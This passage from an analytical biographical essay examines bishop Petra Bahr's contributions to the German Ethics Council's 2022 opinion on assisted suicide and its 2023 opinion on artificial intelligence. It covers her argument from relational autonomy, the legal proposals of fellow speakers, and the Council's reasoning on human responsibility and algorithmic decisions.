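The legal texts mostly support the second view. Under the Act, members exercise their office in person and independently. Under the 2018 rules of procedure, which applied during Bahr's first term, they are also not bound by instructions, put forward their personal convictions and answer only to their conscience. However, the German text of the Act is less clear-cut than the English translation, because it says that members *represent* the listed concerns rather than "specializing in" them.

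Freedom from instructions is also weaker evidence of independence than it seems. The Basic Law gives members of the Bundestag the same freedom in nearly the same words, and they usually vote with their party. A party doesn't need to instruct people whose convictions it already knew when it chose them.

The CDU/CSU replaced Bahr with another Protestant bishop, as if the seat belonged to the Protestant church, although the Act reserves no seats. This is the strongest sign that her seat was partly institutional. The Council also listed Bahr under her church title, and her job in Hanover included representing the church in politics and society. But a single succession is weak evidence, and it shows more about how the CDU/CSU chooses members than about how Bahr argued on the Council.

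Her work on normality suggests the opposite. The standards she named were dignity, self-determination and justice, which a secular colleague could accept without sharing her faith. This is only mild evidence, because her church hardly had a fixed position on normality to defend.

A better test needs a question on which the churches do have a known position, and a record of which members supported what. Under the Council's rules, an Opinion with competing recommendations normally names the members who support each one, and dissenters can add their own statement. Graumann regarded this as the Council's real strength, because it presents minority views as alternatives instead of simply outvoting them. It also limits what a religious bloc could achieve, although politicians may still look only at the majority's recommendation. Assisted suicide is the obvious subject for such a test. Schmidt-Salomon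 had expected the worst of the new members on this subject, and Bahr belonged to the group that drafted the Council's 2022 opinion on suicide.

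## Her part in the Council's opinions on assisted suicide and artificial intelligence

Bahr set out her own view of assisted suicide in a short paper for members of parliament in April 2022. The opinions on suicide (September 2022) and artificial intelligence (March 2023) are collective texts of the German Ethics Council, and her contribution to them is much harder to identify.

### The ruling of 2020 and the meeting of 2022

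On 26 February 2020, the Federal Constitutional Court struck down section 217 of the Criminal Code, which banned organised assistance with suicide. The judges held that everyone, ill or healthy, has a right to a self-determined death and may accept help that others freely offer, but that parliament could still protect people from decisions that are not really their own.

The Council invited members of parliament to an online meeting on 5 April 2022 about new rules for assisted suicide. The programme, Deutscher Ethikrat's *Neuregelung der Suizidhilfe* (2022), includes a short paper by each of the eight speakers. They shared half an hour, and ninety minutes of discussion followed. Just under 100 members of parliament and their staff took part, according to the acknowledgements in Deutscher Ethikrat's *Suizid* (2022).

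### Bahr's paper on autonomy

Bahr asked in her title how autonomous we really are. Her answer relies on relational autonomy, the idea that people learn to decide for themselves through relationships with others and still depend on those relationships when they decide. The concept comes from feminist philosophy and medical ethics.

Her paper has six theses. She first observed that more people were dying by assisted suicide and more were saying that they wanted to. She wrote that managers of church-run institutions noticed this too, although the people who raised the subject often did not distinguish assisted suicide from other ways of accompanying the dying. Bahr gave no figures, but as a regional bishop she was well placed to hear such reports. She also sat on the board of trustees of the Diakoniestiftung Hannover, a Protestant welfare foundation, according to the German Ethics Council.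 In the paper, she called for better information and for counselling that could include the people close to the patient.

Bahr left open whether the ruling had started a slow change in how people die or only brought an existing trend into the open. But she thought attitudes to dying were changing, because fewer people had ties to a church and more wanted to control the meaning of every part of their lives. In her view, the powerlessness people felt during the pandemic had strengthened that wish.

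Bahr argued that parliament had to legislate because the Court had put so much weight on self-determination. In her view, the lack of rules left a "wild" in-between space, which was most dangerous for people whose wish to die came from outside pressure that they had sometimes internalized. For example, an old woman who has heard for years what her care costs may sincerely say that she wants to die. Bahr wrote that parliament had to define the need for protection precisely if it wanted to prevent abuse and keep assisted suicide the exception.

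In her fourth thesis, she thought one could read relational autonomy as part of the intellectual background of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, since even human dignity needs other people who respond to it. She therefore thought lawmakers should consider how an assisted suicide affects doctors, nurses, psychologists and chaplains, and above all the people left behind, whose distress she believed most people underestimate.

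She also wanted more research into wishes to die and how they change, for example after a diagnosis, violence or long loneliness. In the same thesis she warned that liberalisation might restrict the freedom of some people, such as religious people looking for an institution where nobody offers assisted suicide. She ended by telling the politicians that the ruling left them no morally "right" solution, and that they would have to weigh the matter thoroughly, decide it politically and explain it well.

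The warning about pressure is the best part of the paper. It does not depend on a religious premise, and someone who cares only about self-determination has every reason to share it. Bahr also used relational autonomy to bring in the suffering of relatives. That suffering matters morally, but it does not show that the decision was not the person's own, because people can freely decide to do things that devastate their families.

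The idea also needs a criterion for when influence makes a decision unfree, which Bahr did not supply. If relationships make autonomy possible, other people have influenced every decision, including the decision to go on living, so influence alone cannot make a decision unfree. Her aim of keeping assisted suicide exceptional has a similar gap, because the right the Court described does not depend on how many people use it. A rise in numbers is therefore worrying only if many of the decisions are not free.

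The paper is useful evidence in the dispute over church members because another theologian at the meeting, Franz-Josef Bormann, did argue from a church's position. He introduced his demands as the view of the Catholic Church and began by saying that the predominant view in all world religions is that suicide is morally impermissible. Bahr, though she held a bishop's office, did not condemn suicide or appeal to church teaching.

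### The four lawyers

Four law professors spoke at the same meeting. Helmut Frister, spokesperson of the working group on suicide, thought it a mistake to replace section 217 with another general criminal ban, since helping someone exercise a freedom is not normally a wrong that deserves punishment. He wanted the law to regulate access to suitable drugs. A doctor with basic psychiatric training would inform the person and confirm in writing that the decision was free, usually after a visit to a recognised counselling centre. Someone suffering severely could skip the centre, but a second doctor would then have to assess the decision. Frister opposed long procedures because mental disorders fluctuate, and an assessment is a poor guide to someone's state many months later.

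He also pointed out that careless helpers can already be prosecuted under existing law. Someone who assists a suicide that is not freely chosen commits negligent homicide if they could have noticed this, and manslaughter or even murder if they did notice. Criminal law therefore applied even in Bahr's wild space. Still, a prosecution comes after the death and gives a conscientious doctor little guidance on how to check a decision beforehand.

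Frauke Rostalski saw another weakness in the existing offences, which require prosecutors to prove that the suicide was not free. This is often difficult. She proposed punishing anyone who assists or prompts a suicide when the circumstances do not entitle them to assume that the person's will is free of serious defects. She would apply the same rule to killing on request, which Germany bans altogether, and so allow it when the request is free. Rostalski and Bahr both worried about manipulated wishes, but Bahr aimed to keep assisted suicide exceptional, which suggests she would permit far less than Rostalski's proposal.

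Volker Lipp mostly explained the legal position. He stressed that the Court had not instructed parliament to legislate, and he spoke only of a possible new law. Sigrid Graumann told the same meeting that the Court had called for new rules. Lipp's reading is closer to the ruling, which permitted rules but did not require them. Bahr's demand for a law was therefore a political judgement, not a consequence of the ruling. She and Lipp agreed about the people at risk. He wrote that many suicides come from mental illness, fear of a painful death or fear of burdening relatives, and that people in these situations primarily need help with their crisis.

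Steffen Augsberg came closest to Bahr. He too thought the growing numbers made it hard to recommend doing nothing and denied that there was a "right" solution, but he explained the dilemma more exactly. The Court wanted people to have a real chance of finding help, but it also recognised a need for procedures that protect their autonomy, and strict procedures reduce that chance. Augsberg would resolve the conflict in favour of protection, while admitting that opponents would certainly challenge effective restrictions in Court. In his view, everybody wanted to protect autonomy but disagreed over whether the greater danger was to people determined to die, whom the law might obstruct, or to undecided people, whom it might fail to protect.

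On that question Bahr was clearly more concerned about the undecided. Unlike Frister and Rostalski, she did not propose a rule, so she did not specify in her paper how long someone should wait, who should assess them or what should happen to a helper who breaks the law.

### What the Council concluded about suicide

The Council published its opinion on 22 September 2022. Buyx (2022), in *Pressekonferenz anlässlich der Veröffentlichung der Stellungnahme „Suizid“*, said that the Council was not discussing the bills before parliament and was making no specific recommendations for regulation.

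The Council explained when a decision to die is *freiverantwortlich*, or freely responsible. The German Ethics Council (2022) translated this as "fully autonomous", which is slightly misleading because the Council treats self-determination as a matter of degree and requires a sufficient degree of it. The required degree is especially high for suicide because it is irreversible, but the state may not set it so high that people cannot exercise the right in practice.

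According to the summary in Deutscher Ethikrat's *Suizid* (2022), a freely responsible decision has to meet several conditions:

- The person knows the facts that matter to the decision.
- They can judge those facts realistically and weigh them against one another.
- They have thought the decision over, and it is serious and lasting.
- The decision is sufficiently their own.

The Council separated facts from values here. Someone who wants to die because they wrongly believe their pain is untreatable does not meet the first condition, but someone who understands the treatment and rejects it may meet all four, however strange their reasons seem to others. A mental illness does not by itself rule out a free decision. Anyone who denies that an ill person is deciding freely has to justify this in the individual case.

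The Council gave a fuller criterion than Bahr had for when influence makes a decision unfree. It held that coercion, threats and deception do so, and that subtler pressure can in individual cases. Incitement and advertising may impair self-determination without removing it. The Council conceded that many real cases fall between these categories.

The Council thought that most people who decide to die do so in great distress, but that such decisions can still be free. The state and society still have a duty to relieve that distress. Much of the opinion is about prevention, from public information to help for groups at higher risk and individuals in immediate danger. The Council assigned duties to families, professionals, institutions such as care homes, and the state, which it wanted to provide permanent funding. A care home may refuse to allow assisted suicide on its premises, but it should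 make its policy clear to future residents. This comes close to the safe spaces Bahr had mentioned.

In *Suizidprävention als genuin ethisches Erfordernis*, a statement for the Bundestag's legal affairs committee, Lob-Hüdepohl (2022) wrote that probably more than 90 percent of people who want to die do not form that wish freely and responsibly. If he is right, prevention matters far more than any rule on assistance. He also argues that prevention restricts nobody's freedom, because it gives people back options they can no longer see.

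Like Bahr, the Council adopted a relational understanding of self-determination. It described dependence on others as the condition of self-determination rather than a threat to it, whereas Bahr had written mostly about the threats. Bahr also wanted to prevent a "normalised" expansion of assisted suicide, but the Council was in favour of respect for a person's final decision becoming normal, and saw a problem only where normalisation endangers individual freedom.

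The relational passage may have come from Bahr, who belonged to the working group and had argued for the idea five months earlier, but the idea is common in medical ethics and others in the group could have brought it in. Lob-Hüdepohl's influence is easier to trace. He had warned the members of parliament about "precarious self-determination", meaning decisions that people can still make freely but in which they give way to what others expect, and the opinion uses the same unusual term.

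### Whether anyone dissented

The Council adopted the opinion unanimously, according to Lob-Hüdepohl, who was deputy spokesperson of the working group. The full text's table of contents lists no dissenting statement. If Bahr voted, she therefore supported the opinion, including its demand that others respect a freely responsible suicide. This is evidence against the fear that the new religious members would simply defend the old ban.

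The Council's opinion on suicide is not strong evidence of Bahr's own views, because the members agreed on a text that left out their disagreements about the law. The Council stated that its members judged suicide, assistance and the ruling differently. Some thought that a person may decline information about alternatives they would never consider, while others wanted comprehensive information and compulsory counselling for everyone. Members also disagreed about whether minors can ever decide freely about suicide, and whether someone can request assistance in advance for a time when they can no longer decide. The summary does not name the supporters of either side, so Bahr's position on these questions is unknown.

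### *Mensch und Maschine*

The Council's opinion on artificial intelligence (AI), *Mensch und Maschine* ("human and machine"), followed on 20 March 2023. Buyx (2023) said in *Pressekonferenz anlässlich der Veröffentlichung der Stellungnahme „Mensch und Maschine“* that it was partly a response to an October 2020 request from Wolfgang Schäuble, then president of the Bundestag. Bahr was a member of the working group, whose spokesperson was Judith Simon, a professor of ethics in information technology.

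The philosophical argument starts from human action. To act in the full sense is to do something intentionally, and people are responsible for what they do intentionally. The Council held that machines cannot have intentions. Julian Nida-Rümelin, who presented this part, quoted Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that nothing we could observe from outside would be the intention itself. However convincing a machine's answers are, they do not show that it means anything by them. The Council also tied human reason to the living body, which it regarded as part of a person's identity. It concluded that people can use machines to extend what they do but cannot hand over responsibility to machines or share it with them.

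Nida-Rümelin said that the Council opposed the mistakes of treating people as highly developed machines and treating AI as a kind of person. The Council wrote *Künstliche Intelligenz* with a capital K throughout to mark the term as only a name.

The machine-learning researcher Matthias Bethge had already raised a difficulty at the Council's public hearing on 25 February 2021. According to the transcript, Deutscher Ethikrat's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mensch-Maschine-Schnittstellen* (2021), he asked how anyone could know that he himself felt something and was not just behaving as if he did. Nida-Rümelin replied that people could not even do science together without assuming that others have beliefs and expectations. This is a good reason to attribute minds to people, but it does not by itself justify denying them to machines, so that denial has to rest mainly on the claim about the body.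 Bethge preferred to separate intelligence from consciousness altogether, and thought that a system could learn ethics without being conscious.

Ulrike von Luxburg, another machine-learning researcher at the hearing, said that AI cannot take responsibility because it is not a person, and that whoever trains a system has to choose sensible data and tests. One can accept this practical conclusion without settling what an intention is. A court cannot usefully fine or imprison a model, and an authority that blames its software leaves the people it has harmed with nobody to answer them.

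The opinion appeared four months after the release of ChatGPT, and parts of it quickly became dated. Nida-Rümelin gave vocabulary and arithmetic as examples of where AI tools could replace teachers, but current systems can handle far more of the curriculum. The argument about responsibility has held up better because it doesn't depend on how well machines perform. That also means no achievement by a machine could count against it, so the argument will not persuade anyone who judges minds by what they can do.

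### The test and one application

According to its press release on the science news service idw, the Council judges any use of AI by whether it extends or diminishes human authorship and the conditions for responsible action. Authorship here means roughly that people direct their own lives and actions. Simon explained that the answer can differ from person to person, because a system that gives some people more options may take options away from others.

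The Council applied the test to four fields. In medicine it welcomed AI's help with diagnosis but rejected replacing doctors entirely, even where staff are short. In schools it wanted AI to support individual learning without monitoring pupils or damaging their relationship with teachers. In public communication it worried about commercial platforms that narrow what users see and decide by their own rules which posts to delete, and it raised the possibility of a publicly run alternative.

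Public administration offers the clearest example of how the test works. Von Luxburg told the hearing about a report that an employment office was considering software to sort unemployed people by how easily they could find work. The software would learn from past cases, so if women had more often worked part-time and migrants had more often done low-skilled jobs, its assessments of new applicants would repeat those patterns.

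The software might extend the caseworker's authorship by saving time and identifying people who need more support. But the applicant may be worse off. If the caseworker simply follows the score, the applicant cannot dispute the reasons for it, and an old disadvantage is repeated in what looks like a neutral calculation. The caseworker also loses out if it is no longer clear who made the decision. The Council therefore demanded high, binding standards of accuracy, non-discrimination and traceability for state decisions with serious consequences, and outside checks on whether authorities meet them.

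Simon raised a more fundamental objection to predictions about individuals: even if software gives a 99 percent probability that someone will commit a crime, we cannot know whether the person in front of us is the one in a hundred who won't. That is correct, but the same is true of an experienced official's hunch. Augsberg had suggested at the hearing that we are simply used to human weaknesses and not yet to those of algorithms. Von Luxburg agreed that judges are not entirely fair either, and thought that people might one day measure the fairness of both. The better objection to the software is that it can repeat the same error in thousands of cases.

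The Council kept working on AI, which it called a permanent topic in its annual report for 2023. In June 2024 it held an online event on AI and the formation of political opinion, and Simon was among the people introduced in the programme (Deutscher Ethikrat (2024)). The event followed up on the opinion's section on public communication.

### Bahr and technology policy

Bahr did not speak at the 2021 hearing, according to the transcript's list of speakers, although the Council's four other Christian theologians all asked questions. Buyx, Nida-Rümelin and Simon, not Bahr, presented the opinion to the press. The opinion's account of reason and responsibility is therefore the Council's and cannot be quoted as hers. It fits her later remark that nobody can judge another person's dignity from their behaviour, but that remark was about people.

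Her German Ethics Council profile does not list AI among her focus areas. She came closest to leading the Council's work on digital technology as spokesperson of the group for its 2023 conference on the "metaverse".

Outside the Council, her connection to technology policy was her board seat at Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, the Berlin think tank now called interface. Her time on the board ended in 2022, after the Council began work on *Mensch und Maschine* but before it published the opinion.
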